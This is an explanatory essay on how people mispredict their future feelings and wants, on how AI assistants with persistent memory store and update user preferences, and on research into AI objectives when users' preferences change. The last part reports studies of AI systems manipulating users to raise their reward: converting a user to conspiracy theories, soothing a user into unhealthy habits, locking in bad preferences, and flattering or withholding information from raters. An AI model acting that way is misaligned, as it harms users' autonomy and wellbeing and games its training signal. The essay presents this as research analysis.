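Psychologists have mostly studied how well people predict their emotions, which they call affective forecasting, rather than how well people predict what they will want. People are usually right about whether an event will feel good or bad. *Do We Know What We Enjoy?* gives the example of sushi. People can generally tell in advance whether they will find it pleasant or disgusting. They go wrong by expecting their feelings to be stronger or longer-lasting than they turn out to be, an error called the impact bias.

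In one well-known study, assistant professors predicted that getting or being denied tenure would affect them more than former assistant professors said it had affected them. In another, people predicted how various changes over the next decade, including a decline in sport fishing and the arrival of more coffee shops, would affect their well-being. They predicted larger effects than other people reported from similar changes over the past decade. *Negative Valence Effect in Affective Forecasting* lists elections, football matches, romantic break-ups and Valentine's Day among the events for which researchers have found the same pattern.

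The impact bias is consistent with projection bias, even though people seem to predict too much change in the first and too little in the second. A professor who dreads being denied tenure judges her future life by her present standards, on which tenure matters most. If she would come to care about other things, she overestimates the change in her mood because she underestimates the change in what she wants.

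Overlooking adaptation can't be the whole explanation. *A pilot study investigating affective forecasting biases with a novel virtual reality-based paradigm* found that people predicted stronger emotions than they felt when they experienced the events in virtual reality, where they had little time to adapt. *Does subjective socioeconomic status moderate the effect of basic psychological need satisfaction* describes another proposed cause, focusing, in which people think about the event and forget everything else that will be going on. Memory may also contribute. According to *Time heals all wounds?*, extreme examples of an event come to mind most easily, so someone imagining a break-up may think of the worst one she has known.

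### Did the questions exaggerate the error?

In 2012 Linda Levine and colleagues argued that much of the impact bias came from the way researchers asked their questions. Suppose they ask a voter how she will feel in general a week after her candidate loses. Because they have just mentioned the loss, she may say how she will feel *about the loss*. A week after the election they ask how she feels in general, and her answer also reflects her job, her children and the weather. She appears to have overestimated her reaction, though she may have been right about how the loss would feel. *Transformative Experiences, Cognitive Modelling and Affective Forecasting* reports this criticism and treats the status of the bias as still debated, with Timothy Wilson and Daniel Gilbert on the other side.

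The obvious remedy is to ask about the event both times, as Moeck, Grewal and colleagues (2026) did with 69 students and alumni in the United States in *Affective Forecasting Accuracy in Everyday Life*. Each morning for two weeks, participants named the thing they were least looking forward to that day and predicted how they would feel during it. In the evening they rated how it had made them feel. On a scale from 1 to 5, they overestimated their negative feelings by 0.16 and underestimated their positive ones by 0.15. The errors for boredom and anxiety were about twice as large, and there was no clear error for sadness or disgust.

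So a bias remains when the wording matches, but it is small, and may be even smaller than this figure suggests. People whose predictions are sometimes too gloomy and sometimes too cheerful will tend to choose an event they are too gloomy about as the day's worst. In about a quarter of the evening surveys, participants also said the event had not gone at all as they expected. Someone who expects an argument but has a civil conversation has not misjudged how arguments make her feel.

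Laboratory studies sometimes find larger errors. In *Be optimistic or be cautious?*, people who made offers in an allocation task predicted a happiness score of 7.05 if their offer was accepted, but their actual score was 6.35. The error was similar in a second sample and slightly smaller for bad outcomes.

In their other study, Moeck and colleagues asked 209 Australians to predict how they would feel the next day and over the next week. They then contacted them nine times a day for a week to ask how they felt at that moment, and also asked them to look back at the end of each day and of the week. The averages, out of 100, were:

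| | Predicted | Felt at the time | Remembered |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Positive, next day** | 46.6 | 43.4 | 44.6 |
| **Negative, next day** | 29.5 | 23.7 | 29.5 |
| **Positive, next week** | 46.7 | 43.4 | 48.9 |
| **Negative, next week** | 39.7 | 23.7 | 31.6 |

People made their largest error about the week ahead, which they expected to be far more unpleasant than it was. For the next day, they predicted more negative feelings than they reported during the day, but their predictions almost exactly matched what they remembered that evening. Perhaps people predict a day by recalling similar days, and remember those days as worse than they were.

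People sometimes underestimate how strongly they will feel. Moeck's team cite studies in which participants did this when predicting how much they would enjoy talking to strangers and how bad they would feel when others excluded them. They also cite a meta-analysis which found that people tend to mispredict the level of their future feelings but correctly predict which events will make them feel better or worse than others.

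### Illness and disability

People who don't have a serious illness usually think living with it would be worse than patients say it is. In a 1978 study, non-patients predicted that quality of life on chronic dialysis would be 0.39, on a scale where 0 is as bad as death and 1 is perfect health. Dialysis patients rated it at 0.56. A study of colostomies found a similar gap.

Loewenstein and colleagues think healthy people underestimate how much they would adapt to dialysis. Their model separates being on dialysis from how accustomed the patient is to it, and a healthy person imagines dialysis as someone unaccustomed to it. The gap between healthy people's predictions and patients' ratings isn't enough to calculate the strength of this bias, *a*, because that also depends on how bad dialysis would seem to someone new to it. If a new patient would rate it at 0.35, the healthy people's prediction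 of 0.39 implies that *a* is about 0.8. If she would rate it at 0.14, *a* is about 0.4.

The gap might also arise because patients use the scale differently, calling a day "good" that a healthy person would call bearable. But when researchers made the scale more precise, the gap grew. Or healthy people might focus on the illness and forget that patients also have friends and hobbies. Peter Ubel and two colleagues tested this in 2003 with a range of exercises meant to widen people's attention, but the exercises lowered their estimates of patients' quality of life. Asking people to think carefully about adaptation sometimes brought their estimates closer to the patients' own. This supports the adaptation explanation, although asking about adaptation may also hint at the answer the researchers want.

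Comparisons of patients with healthy people are limited because the two groups are different people. A better study asked patients waiting for a kidney transplant to predict their quality of life in a year, both with a transplant and without one, and then followed them. Those who got a transplant reported a lower quality of life than they had predicted, and those who didn't reported a higher one. The patients who didn't get a transplant were already living with kidney failure when they made their predictions, so their error would be surprising if people mispredicted illness only because it was unfamiliar.

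People don't adapt to everything. The patients' 0.56 is still well below perfect health. Uncertainty about whether a condition is permanent can hinder adaptation, as can constant reminders of how things used to be. Noise is a different kind of exception, because people seem to expect to get used to it but instead find it more and more irritating.

People can also have a reason unrelated to prediction to rate life with an illness lower than patients do. A mountaineer may accept that he would be cheerful within a few years of losing the use of his legs, and still rate that life low because he wants to be climbing at sixty, whether or not he would miss it by then. In the terms used earlier, he has an unconditional now-for-then desire. Patients' reports can correct his forecast of how he would feel, but they don't show that his desire is a mistake.

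### Feelings, tastes and values

At twenty-five, the woman in Nagel's case could make three mistakes about her quiet old age. She could overestimate how bored she will feel. She could be wrong about her tastes, failing to see that she will come to like gardening more than sailing. Or she could be wrong about her values, failing to see that she will stop thinking of an adventurous life as the better way to live. She could also make only some of these mistakes. She might correctly predict that she will enjoy a comfortable life but wrongly assume that she will always be a little ashamed of it.

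The evidence is strongest for mistakes about tastes, but it covers only hours and weeks. Researchers can change whether people are hungry or own an object, and people's errors go in the direction that projection bias implies. Applying these findings to changes of taste over fifty years is a large extrapolation. People also tend to expect stronger feelings than they end up having, but in daily life the errors are often small, and they depend on how the question is worded and when people report what they felt. The evidence for mistakes about values is the weakest because it comes mostly from studies of the end of history illusion, which rely on people's memories of how much they have changed.

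We can still apply the model to Nagel's case to show how projection bias could affect a lifelong plan. Suppose the woman's −5 means that she would dislike a quiet life if she had it now, and that she will rate it at 7 when she is seventy-five. With *a* at 0.4, she will predict 0.6 × 7 − 0.4 × 5 = 2.2. She correctly expects to mind a quiet life less by then, but she may still turn down a life that would suit her very well. If the −5 is instead an ideal she holds for her old age, she isn't making a forecast that the model could correct.

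### Making better forecasts

People can sometimes avoid projection bias by choosing when to decide. Someone buying food that she will eat when she is full can shop when she is full, and someone tempted to buy a tent on a sunny morning can reconsider when it rains. Loewenstein and colleagues point out that people may know they buy too much when hungry and still misjudge each item in the shop. A rule such as never shopping before dinner can therefore work better than trying to predict more carefully on the spot.

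This is harder with illness or parenthood, because nobody can try out the later state first, but other people are already in it. A person facing dialysis can compare her own estimate, which will be about 0.39 if she is typical, with patients' reports, which average 0.56. Unless she has reason to think she is unlike the patients, their figure is the better guide to how she will find it. She should ask them how they are doing now as well as how the past year was, since the Australians remembered their week as more unpleasant than it had felt at the time. She should also consider whose reports are missing, because people who gave up on a treatment, a career or a country are harder to find than those who stayed, and those who stayed probably liked it more.

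For ordinary days, it helps to trust one's sense of which days will be better or worse, but not one's sense of how much. When participants in the Australian study expected to feel 20 points more positive than usual the next day, they felt only about 5 points more positive on average. Part of this gap may come from careless ratings rather than real exaggeration, but in either case, scaling down a forecast of tomorrow's mood should make it more accurate.

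## How assistants with persistent memory store and update preferences

Many AI assistants now have persistent memory, which keeps information about a user for use in later conversations. When a user tells such an assistant how she likes things done, she leaves a record of what she wanted at that moment. If she changes and the record doesn't, the assistant will act on a preference she no longer holds.

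Suppose Nadia tells her assistant in March that she likes long, exploratory answers, but starts running a department in June and wants short ones from then on. The assistant has forgotten her preference if it gives her short answers in April because it lost her March request. It has failed to update if it still gives her long answers in July, despite having records of both the request and the new job. It has updated on too little if she asks for two lines one hurried evening in April and it then keeps every answer to two lines for weeks.

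A larger memory helps an assistant remember a user's preferences, but does not help it update them when they change. Making the assistant quicker to update helps with this, but also makes it more likely to change stored preferences on too little evidence.

### From a remark to a stored preference

The software first has to extract a preference from the conversation, usually by having a language model read what the user wrote and produce a short note. Users rarely state their preferences, so the model often has to infer them from a complaint or a correction, and it can easily infer too much. For example, it may record "Don't remind me tonight" as "dislikes reminders".

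A useful note records a preference along with when and in what context the user expressed it. Context matters because the same user may want short answers at work and long ones about history. A now-for-then preference is one the user holds now about a later time, so the note needs both the date she expressed it and the date it takes effect. For example, she might ask the assistant today to discourage her from consulting after she retires.

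The next step is retrieval, which means giving the model the right notes when it writes an answer. If the notes are short, the software can include all of them every time. Otherwise it has to search. A common method represents each text as a list of numbers, so that texts on similar subjects get similar lists, and fetches the notes whose lists are closest to that of the user's question. This works well if she asks about her sister's birthday, but less well for her preference about length, because a question about tax law doesn't resemble a complaint about long answers.

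When two stored notes about a user's preferences conflict, the simplest rule is to follow the newer one. But the newer note may come from a different context or a passing mood, so the system might do better to keep both with their dates, or to ask the user.

Finally, a system can let notes fade over time. MemoryBank, a research system, uses Hermann Ebbinghaus's forgetting curve to set how strongly it retains each memory. Fading removes clutter, but a user's silence is weak evidence that she has changed. Someone with a nut allergy may not mention it for a year. Deletion differs from fading because the user can ask for it even when the note is still accurate.

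### What ChatGPT and Claude do

ChatGPT originally kept a list of saved memories. Thurrott, a technology news site, quotes OpenAI as saying that these often became stale, could contradict one another and relied on users to manage updates. In June 2026 OpenAI began rolling out a new version of "dreaming", a background process that reviews past chats and revises the memory automatically. OpenAI says one of its aims is for memory to account for the passage of time. If a user is planning a birthday party for next Saturday, the memory should no longer list the party as upcoming once that Saturday has passed.

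Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization* reports that, in OpenAI's own tests, ChatGPT's adherence to preferences rose from 55.3 percent in 2025 to 71.3 percent in 2026, and its long-term accuracy rose from 52.2 to 75.1 percent. ChatGPT still failed more than a quarter of the preference tests in 2026.

Anthropic's assistant, Claude, used to summarise a user's chats every 24 hours. Since August 2026, according to Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it*, it has added to a set of short files during the conversation. If a user mentions that a deadline has moved, the next conversation can start from the new date.

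The companies' help pages, OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* and Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*, describe these controls:

| | ChatGPT | Claude |
|---|---|---|
| **What it stores** | A continually updated summary, or a list of saved memories in the older version | Short files, one per topic |
| **What users can see** | A summary that may leave things out | Every topic file |
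| **How users can correct it** | Edit the summary, or report an error in a chat | Edit or delete a file, or ask for a change in a chat |
| **Health, religion and similar topics** | May appear if the user shares them | Left out unless the user opts in |
| **If the user deletes the original chat** | A separate saved memory can remain | The memory remains |
| **Chats that create no memories** | Temporary chats | Incognito chats |

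To delete something completely, a ChatGPT user may have to remove it from the summary, the saved memories, old chats, files and connected apps. The option "Don't mention this again" makes ChatGPT refer to the information less but leaves the source in place. Claude users can turn memory off, but according to TechRepublic's *Claude Memory Now Follows You Into Cowork* (2026), they have no separate settings for chat and for Cowork, Anthropic's tool for longer tasks.

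Neither company explains on its help pages how its system chooses between an old preference and a new one, or how quickly an unconfirmed preference fades, though users can check much of the result. ChatGPT may list sources below an answer, such as a past chat or a saved memory, but OpenAI warns that the list may not include everything that shaped the answer. Users also have to notice a problem before they can correct it. Someone whose tastes have changed may find the answers slightly off without suspecting that a preference saved last year is the cause.

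### How fast should an estimate move?

One simple update rule is a running average. Let 1 mean that Nadia wants long answers and 0 that she wants short ones. After each turn of the conversation, the system takes a new reading and combines it with the old estimate:

new estimate = 0.9 × old estimate + 0.1 × latest reading

If the estimate starts at 1 and every later reading is 0, it falls to 0.9, then 0.81, and is 0.9ⁿ after *n* turns. It is 0.53 after six turns and 0.48 after seven. An assistant that writes at length whenever the estimate is above one half would therefore need seven signs of the new preference before it stopped.

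The system could react faster by keeping only 0.3 of the old estimate. A single reading of 0 would then bring the estimate down to 0.3, and the assistant would switch at once. But it would also switch after one hurried request, because the first sign of a lasting change looks the same as a passing mood.

Sun, Zhang and Zeng (2025), in *Preference-Aware Memory Update for Long-Term LLM Agents*, propose a compromise called PAMU. It takes a running average, which moves slowly, and a plain average of the last few readings, which moves quickly, and then a weighted average of the two. The table assumes a short average over three turns, a running average that keeps 0.9, and equal weights:

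| Turns since the change | Running average, keeps 0.9 | Running average, keeps 0.3 | Last three turns | PAMU-style combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.67 | 0.78 |
| **2** | 0.81 | 0.09 | 0.33 | 0.57 |
| **3** | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.36 |
| **7** | 0.48 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.24 |

The combination falls below one half at the third turn instead of the seventh. After a single stray remark it never drops below 0.78, so the assistant wouldn't switch.

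PAMU also uses the gap between the two averages to detect change. In this example, a lasting change produces a gap of 0.23 after one turn, 0.48 after two and 0.73 after three. A stray remark never produces a gap of more than about 0.25. A threshold of 0.4 would therefore detect the change at the second turn and ignore the remark. (PAMU first divides the gap by a measure of how much the averages vary, which this example leaves out.)

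No such rule can distinguish a lasting change from a mood that lasts long enough. Three hurried requests in a row would bring the combination down to 0.36 even if Nadia still liked long answers. Another problem is that PAMU measures length and information density from the assistant's own recent answers, so if the assistant has been writing at length by mistake, those answers count as evidence that the user likes long ones.

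The evidence for PAMU is limited too. Sun and colleagues added it to existing memory systems and tested them on questions about long conversations. On questions about time, one system scored 22.35 with the full method, 15.36 without the short average and 14.05 without the long one. But these scores measure how closely the wording of an answer matches a reference answer, so they are weak evidence of whether users get what they want. Sun and colleagues tested changing preferences directly in only one five-turn conversation, which they wrote themselves.

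### Events that imply a change

A system that stores a preference as an average can update it only with new evidence about that preference. When Nadia mentions her new job, she may not say how long she wants answers to be, so a system that tracks only length would not change its average. A person might guess that she will have less time to read. HorizonBench tests whether language models can make such guesses, and its human survey data showed how often people's ratings change after an event.

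Li and colleagues used language models to generate roughly six months of conversations for each of 360 simulated users. Because they generated the users' preferences first, they have a record of what each user wants at every point, which nobody has for real users. In one example, a woman who likes Socratic discussion becomes a chief executive and starts to prefer direct frameworks. She mentions the new job but not the new preference. When she later asks whether it is better to be respected or liked, the model being tested has to pick the most suitable of five replies, including one that fits her current preference and one that fits her old one.

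Of the 4,245 questions, 59 percent concern preferences that have changed. The best of 25 models, Claude Opus 4.5, answered 52.8 percent of all questions correctly. Ten models scored below the 20 percent expected from guessing. They could do worse than chance because Li and colleagues kept only questions that five models had all got wrong without seeing the conversations. This removed many questions whose correct reply looked best to a model that knew nothing about the user.

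In HorizonBench, one of the four wrong replies is outdated, so a model that spread its errors evenly would choose it in 25 percent of them. All 25 models chose it more often than that, in 29.2 percent of their errors on average. They were also less accurate on changed preferences than on unchanged ones, by an average of 2.7 percentage points. These differences are consistent but small, and most models also did badly when preferences hadn't changed, so much of the benchmark's difficulty doesn't come from updating.

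Outdated replies were more common in shorter histories that tested a preference within two weeks of its last appearance, making up 47.7 percent of errors. So models don't choose them only because they have to find the evidence in months of conversation.

Giving the models only a few selected passages lowered their scores. On changed preferences, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 52.1 percent with the full history but only 40 to 43 percent with ten passages, whether they were chosen by a search or were the most recent. One search method found the conversation about the life event for 18.5 percent of questions, fewer than the 22.1 percent a random selection of the same size would have found. The conversation and the question can have few words in common, as when one is about becoming a chief executive and the other is about being liked. With GPT-4.1, Mem0, a system that writes memories as conversations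 arrive, scored 19.9 percent, about the same as the 19.3 percent with the full history.

Li and colleagues tested whether finding the evidence was the main problem by giving two newer models only the relevant conversations for 200 questions. GPT-6 Astra scored 27.0 percent and Gemini 4 Argon 58.0 percent, no better than with the full history. Adding one sentence in which the user stated the change raised the scores by 22 and 11 points, respectively. Even with the relevant evidence, the models often failed to draw the intended conclusion.

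The conversation about an event didn't always make the new preference clear. For 60 questions, Li and colleagues showed three people the old preference and the conversation, and asked them to choose the new preference from five options. A majority chose the intended one for 86.7 percent of the questions, and all three did for 70 percent. The replies were not always clear either. About 82 percent of the time, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon could each identify the preference a reply expressed. If the two problems are independent, only about 71 percent (0.867 × 0.82) of the questions about changes are clear in both respects. A score of 52 percent is about 19 points below that figure and 48 points below a perfect score.

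The simulated users also make inference look safer than it is. A real chief executive may still love Socratic discussion, and in the human survey, fewer than one event in five came with changes as large as those in the benchmark. An assistant that revised a user's preferences after every promotion or house move would usually be doing so on too little evidence. The gain from one added sentence suggests that asking the user would be safer.

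### Finding the evidence without using it

A change in someone's circumstances can make an old note misleading even if she still wants the same things. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) presents 400 scenarios of this kind. For example, a user says that he enjoys cycling to work, and months later mentions that he has broken his leg. He never says that he has stopped cycling, but an assistant shouldn't suggest biking to work tomorrow.

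The researchers placed both remarks in histories of up to 150,000 tokens, the word fragments that language models process, and asked three questions about each scenario. Sometimes the later remark concerns the same fact as the earlier one, as when a user who lives in Seattle signs a lease in Portland. In other scenarios, like the broken leg, it concerns a different fact with consequences for the first. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best of the language models they tested, scored:

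| Question | Example | Same fact | Different fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Asks directly** | Does the user still cycle to work? | 92% | 69% |
| **Assumes the old fact** | Since the user cycles every day, can you plan his bike maintenance? | 30% | 14% |
| **Asks for ordinary help** | Can you suggest a commute plan for this week? | 71% | 55% |

Its overall score was 55.2 percent. The model could usually tell that a fact was out of date when asked, but it went along with a user who assumed the fact was still true. This drop between the first and second rows is worrying because people often build old assumptions into their questions.

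Adding a memory system rarely helped. GPT-4o-mini scored 8.7 percent on its own and between 5.1 and 8.3 percent with four of the five existing systems. The fifth, LightMem, raised the score to 17.8 percent. When a question was based on the old fact, LightMem retrieved the newer remark 77.5 percent of the time, but the answer was still wrong in 99 percent of those cases. The problem began when LightMem stored the new remark. It also retrieved the old note for comparison in 60.5 percent of cases, but marked only 3.3 percent of those notes for updating. Both notes then stayed in memory with nothing to show which was current.

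Chao and colleagues' own prototype, CUPMEM, makes that decision when new information arrives. It searches for older notes that the information might affect, even on other subjects, and keeps each one, marks it stale, replaces it or treats the current situation as unknown. With the same GPT-4o-mini model, it scored 68.0 percent. Most of the gain came from direct questions and false assumptions. On requests for ordinary help, it scored only 32 and 43 percent, well below Gemini 3.1 Pro without any memory system.

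CUPMEM's overall score is less impressive than it looks, because every STALE scenario contains a change. A system that discarded old notes at the slightest hint would do well on these questions but could be very frustrating to use. Some scenarios give only weak evidence of a change. In one, a user who had got used to life in Portland finds a bark scorpion in his boot during a spell of dry heat, and the assistant is supposed to conclude that he no longer lives there, although he might be on holiday.

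The cycling case also shows why a system should store facts and preferences separately. The broken leg makes cycling impossible for a while, but the man may want to cycle as much as ever. If the assistant deletes the preference along with the commuting plan, it will have to relearn that preference when his leg heals.

### How someone wants help

Users also have preferences about how an assistant works with them, such as whether it asks before sending a message. *Why Bother Me Again?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests whether assistants learn these preferences from a user's reactions. Its benchmark, MemPABench, simulates four users whose personalities are taken from characters in *The Big Bang Theory* and *The Office*, with names and workplaces changed. Each user has 14 kinds of preference, which can differ between work and personal life, and goes through 99 sessions over four simulated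 months. Five of each user's preferences change during that time, each after the assistant does something that has an unwelcome result.

The researchers combined four memory systems with four language models. They measured how often the assistant chose the right setting at the end, how often it did so both before and after a change, and how often it got both settings right when a user wanted different things at work and at home:

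| | Right setting | Right before and after a change | Right at work and at home |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No memory** | 49.6% | 11.2% | 21.8% |
| **Single file, read in full** | 59.2% | 25.4% | 14.4% |
| **Three systems that search** | 49.9–50.0% | 10.8–15.0% | 19.9–22.2% |

Random choices would be right 45.2 percent of the time, and right both before and after a change about 20 percent of the time (0.452 × 0.452). Even the file's 25.4 percent is therefore not much better than chance.

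The systems that search gained almost nothing because they seldom found the relevant preference. Readers who checked a sample of the models' input found an applicable preference in 7 of 334 cases with these systems, compared with 60 of 111 with the file. In one case, a user had objected to a reminder she hadn't asked for. All the systems had stored her objection, but one retrieved only the reminder, and the assistant decided to contact her unprompted again.

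The file, by contrast, kept preferences but often omitted where they applied. In a personal session, one user asked the assistant to handle one task at a time. The file listed this as a general rule, so the assistant also followed it at work. Here too the assistant updated on too little, since it applied a remark about one part of the user's life to another.

Some assistants failed to follow the correct setting even when the researchers told them what it was, a problem that better memory can't fix. They chose "terse" and then wrote too much, or chose to hide their reasoning and then listed their reasons.

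Four users based on sitcom characters are a narrow sample, and the researchers had to invent settings that weren't in the scripts. The comparison between the file and the search systems is more reliable than the exact percentages, because the researchers tested every system on the same users and changes.

### Preferences in the wrong place

An assistant can also apply a current, correctly remembered preference where it doesn't belong. A user who likes jokes and emojis in everyday chat probably doesn't want them in a letter asking a court clerk for more time. *BenchPreS* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026) tested this by giving ten models the stored profiles of ten invented users and asking them to write for 39 formal purposes, such as applying for a loan. Human annotators had decided which preferences suited each purpose.

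Gemini 3 Pro followed 89 percent of the suitable preferences but also 86 percent of the unsuitable ones, so it hardly distinguished between them. GPT-5.2 did best, following 87 percent of the suitable preferences and 41 percent of the unsuitable ones. All ten models could recall every preference when asked, so forgetting doesn't explain their mistakes. Reasoning before answering didn't help, because it made models follow more preferences of both kinds.

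An instruction to use only the preferences that suited the task helped a lot. It cut Gemini 3 Pro's use of unsuitable preferences to 13 percent, while its use of suitable ones fell only to 85 percent. With the instruction, GPT-5.2 still followed 22 percent of the unsuitable ones. Much of this problem may therefore come from how developers tell models to use memory, which is easier to change than the models themselves.

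Another reason for restraint is that users often prefer answers written without their stored memories. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports a study in which 87 people compared answers, written with and without their stored memories, to questions from their own ChatGPT histories. With an ordinary instruction to use memories where relevant, they preferred the answer with memory 38.7 percent of the time and the one without it 41.9 percent. When the instruction encouraged the model to personalise wherever possible, the figures were 34.6 and 49.3 percent. The study used only questions for which memory made a substantial difference to the answer, so the results may not hold for everyday questions. Automatic judges favoured the answers with memory considerably more often than the users did, so a company that relies on such judges will probably overestimate how much its users like answers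 that draw on memory.

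## Which of a user's preferences an assistant should serve

Alice has health problems, so she asks her AI assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to ignore those instructions and order her fast food. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) use this case in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* to ask which preferences an assistant should serve when they change. A better memory wouldn't help the assistant decide, because it already has a record of both instructions.

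In a second version of the case, a company has trained the assistant to maximise Alice's future satisfaction. During training, soothing her worries about her health made her more satisfied than encouraging her to eat well, so the assistant soothes her. Alice goes on eating badly, stops feeling guilty and ends up truly satisfied. She now approves of what the assistant did, though it would have horrified her when she first asked for help. Here the assistant is partly responsible for the preferences she now has.

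### A model in which the user can change

Developers often train software by reinforcement learning, which teaches it to choose actions that earn a high total score, called reward. The standard mathematical model has a set of situations, a set of actions, a rule for how actions lead from one situation to the next, and a reward function that scores each step. The reward function stands for what the user wants, and it never changes.

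Carroll and colleagues replace the single reward function with a family of them, R_θ, one for each "cognitive state" θ the user might be in. A cognitive state includes her preferences, beliefs and emotions. The rule for what happens next becomes

T(sₜ₊₁, θₜ₊₁ | sₜ, θₜ, aₜ)

The transition function gives the probability of the next situation s and the user's next cognitive state θ, given the current ones and the assistant's action a. An action can therefore change the user as well as the world around her. The same step can also have several scores, because she might rate it differently in different cognitive states. The problem is "normatively ambiguous" if no way for the assistant to behave is best under every reward function she could come to have.

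Their main example is Bob, whose software can show him conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob hates conspiracy theories and would score the first one at −100, but seeing it would turn him into a conspiracy theorist, who scores each later one at 100. If the software scores each step by Bob's preferences at that step, showing him conspiracy theories for H steps yields

−100 + 100(H − 1) = 100(H − 2)

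If doing nothing scores 0, converting Bob also scores 0 over two steps and scores more than 0 over any longer period. Over thirty steps, it scores 2,800.

The result doesn't depend much on these numbers. Suppose the software can change a user's preferences permanently, and that afterwards she would give higher scores on average than she ever would have without the change. Carroll and colleagues prove that, in a simple class of such cases, changing her is always the best policy if the software plans far enough ahead, because the initial loss is fixed while the gain grows with every step. If changing her loses 5,000 points and she then scores each step 1 point higher, the gain makes up for the loss after 5,000 steps.

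Scoring each step by the user's preferences at the time follows the method that concurrentists and Bykvist use to judge how well someone is doing, which is to look at the diagonal of the attitude matrix. Bob's case therefore resembles Bricker's complacency pill, except that someone else decides whether Bob's preferences change. A concurrentist could accept that Bob will get more of what he wants as a conspiracy theorist and still say that nobody may convert him without asking. But developers can't build that restriction into software by telling it only to maximise Bob's good.

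The mathematics doesn't show that converting Bob is wrong, either. A man who thinks physiotherapy is useless might hate his first session but value every later one. We can give his case exactly the same numbers as Bob's, yet most of us would want the software to get him through the first session. Carroll and colleagues accept that changing the story can reverse our judgement in this way, so we may not be able to identify the right objective from the formal model alone.

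### Serving the preferences the user started with

An obvious remedy is to score every step by the preferences the user had at the start. The software would then leave Bob alone, because the original Bob scores every conspiracy theory at −100. Changing what he wants would also seem pointless, since his new preferences wouldn't count.

But Bob might already be a conspiracy theorist when the software first learns his preferences. It would then keep showing him conspiracy theories, and if he stopped believing them by chance, it would try to convert him back. Updating its record of his preferences periodically might not help, because as long as the software keeps him a conspiracy theorist, he will say each time that he wants more. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. In their more realistic example, a therapy chatbot learns what Charlie likes while he still endorses unhealthy patterns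 of thought, and then encourages those patterns even though he would otherwise have come to question them.

Serving a user's initial preferences can also lead the software to change them. In a variant of Parfit's poet case, Derek longs to be a poet but would hate being one. Software that serves his initial preferences will push him into poetry and keep him there, although he will rate every day of it at −10. The software changes what he wants because it can't fulfill his old ambition otherwise.

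### Eight objectives and what goes wrong with them

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that a developer might give an assistant. The third column of the table shows what each implies for Bob if he starts out hating conspiracy theories. In these cases, the software plans many steps ahead under every objective except the myopic one.

| Objective | Which preferences score a step | Bob | Main problem |
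|---|---|---|---|
| **Real-time** | Those the user has at that step | Convert him | Rewards making users easier to satisfy |
| **Final** | Those the user ends up with | Convert him | Ignores any earlier objection |
| **Initial** | Those the user started with | Leave him alone | Can lock in bad preferences |
| **Natural shifts** | Those the user would have had without the assistant | Leave him alone | Can't aim at improving on that course |
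| **Constrained real-time** | Those the user has at that step, but the assistant may not alter how they develop | Leave him alone | Often permits only inaction |
| **Myopic** | Those the user has now, looking one step ahead | Leave him alone | Misses delayed harms |
| **Privileged** | One set the developer picks as correct | Depends on the choice | Someone has to pick |
| **ParetoUD** | All the sets the user could come to have | Leave him alone | Often permits only inaction |

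The final objective gives the assistant the most freedom to manipulate. Even an assistant that looks only one step ahead scores higher by converting Bob, because the converted Bob does the scoring. Carroll and colleagues think that a standard way of training chatbots resembles this objective. People compare finished answers, and the company trains the model to produce the kind they prefer. Flattering these people or hiding information from them can raise the score, just as a better answer can.

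Some developers have tried to limit software's influence on users by making it look less far ahead. This would protect Bob, since converting him would mean a loss of 100 now, but it encourages clickbait. A misleading headline gets a click today but makes the user trust the service less tomorrow, and software that looks only one step ahead can't account for that later effect. YouTube explored longer horizons partly for this reason.

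The natural-shifts objective avoids freezing people as they are, because it allows changes they would have gone through anyway. But an assistant following it would also push Derek into poetry if he would have gone on dreaming of it. The same problem arises if the assistant treats Derek's youthful preferences as the correct ones.

Carroll and colleagues designed the last objective, ParetoUD, to be safe. The assistant may act only if its overall policy is at least as good as doing nothing under every reward function the user could come to have. Among the policies that pass, it must choose one for which no other passing policy does better under some reward functions without doing worse under others. This permits influence that everyone the user might become would welcome, as a good tutor's might be. But a policy fails if it is worse than doing nothing under even one reward function, so Charlie's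 chatbot may have to stay silent if he could come to hate the idea of therapy.

They conclude that developers have to trade off two risks. An assistant that acts only when its help is unambiguously good will often do nothing, while one that does more relies on somebody's contestable judgement about which influence is acceptable. They are still cautiously optimistic, because people manage without a theory to help friends whose wants change.

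The model's reward functions score what happens, but they can't directly express a preference about which reward function to have, a limitation that Carroll and colleagues acknowledge. Alice's original rule was partly a preference of this kind, since she was trying to keep a future craving from determining what she ate. Representing her rule as just another score for hamburgers leaves out her reason for making it.

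HorizonBench (Li et al., 2026) simplifies in the opposite direction. In its formal model, life events can change a user's preferences, but the assistant's replies cannot. The reward for a reply depends only on what the user wants now, and a reply that fits an earlier preference is wrong by definition. This is reasonable for testing whether a model can keep up with a user, but it assumes an answer to the question about Alice. An assistant trained only to do well on such a test would be trained to order the fast food. The assumption that the assistant has no influence may also be unrealistic, since the benchmark's mix of conversations, which follows data on how people use chatbots, gives emotional support a weight of 26 percent and romantic interactions 22 percent.

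### Three requests

Philosophers' theories about changing desires can help an assistant with requests like Alice's, but they are about what is good for her, and the assistant also needs to know who gets to decide. We can compare her request with two others.

Nadia, from the previous section, asked for long answers in March and now runs a department. She asks her assistant a question about tax law without mentioning length, and the stored note of her preference is probably out of date. Omar, whose first child is due in two months, asks his assistant to help him buy a two-seater sports car. He is sure he will keep wanting it, but the assistant predicts that within a year he will want a family car.

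| | Alice's fast food | Nadia's answer | Omar's car |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Concurrentism** | Order it, unless it frustrates more of her later desires | Short | The car he will want while he has it |
| **Respect for past desires** | Some reason to refuse | Short | Today's wish may keep some weight after he loses it |
| **Global preferences** | Depends on how she now wants her life to go | Short | Depends on the life he wants as a father |
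| **Weighted selves** | Depends on the weights | Short | Depends on the weights and the chance that he changes |

Concurrentists don't have to give Alice whatever she asks for. They give her old rule no weight in itself, but they do count the desires she will have next month about that month. If tonight's meal is worth 5 to her but makes her feel slightly worse on each of the next hundred days, at a loss of 0.1 a day, the total loss is 10 and the meal does her more harm than good.

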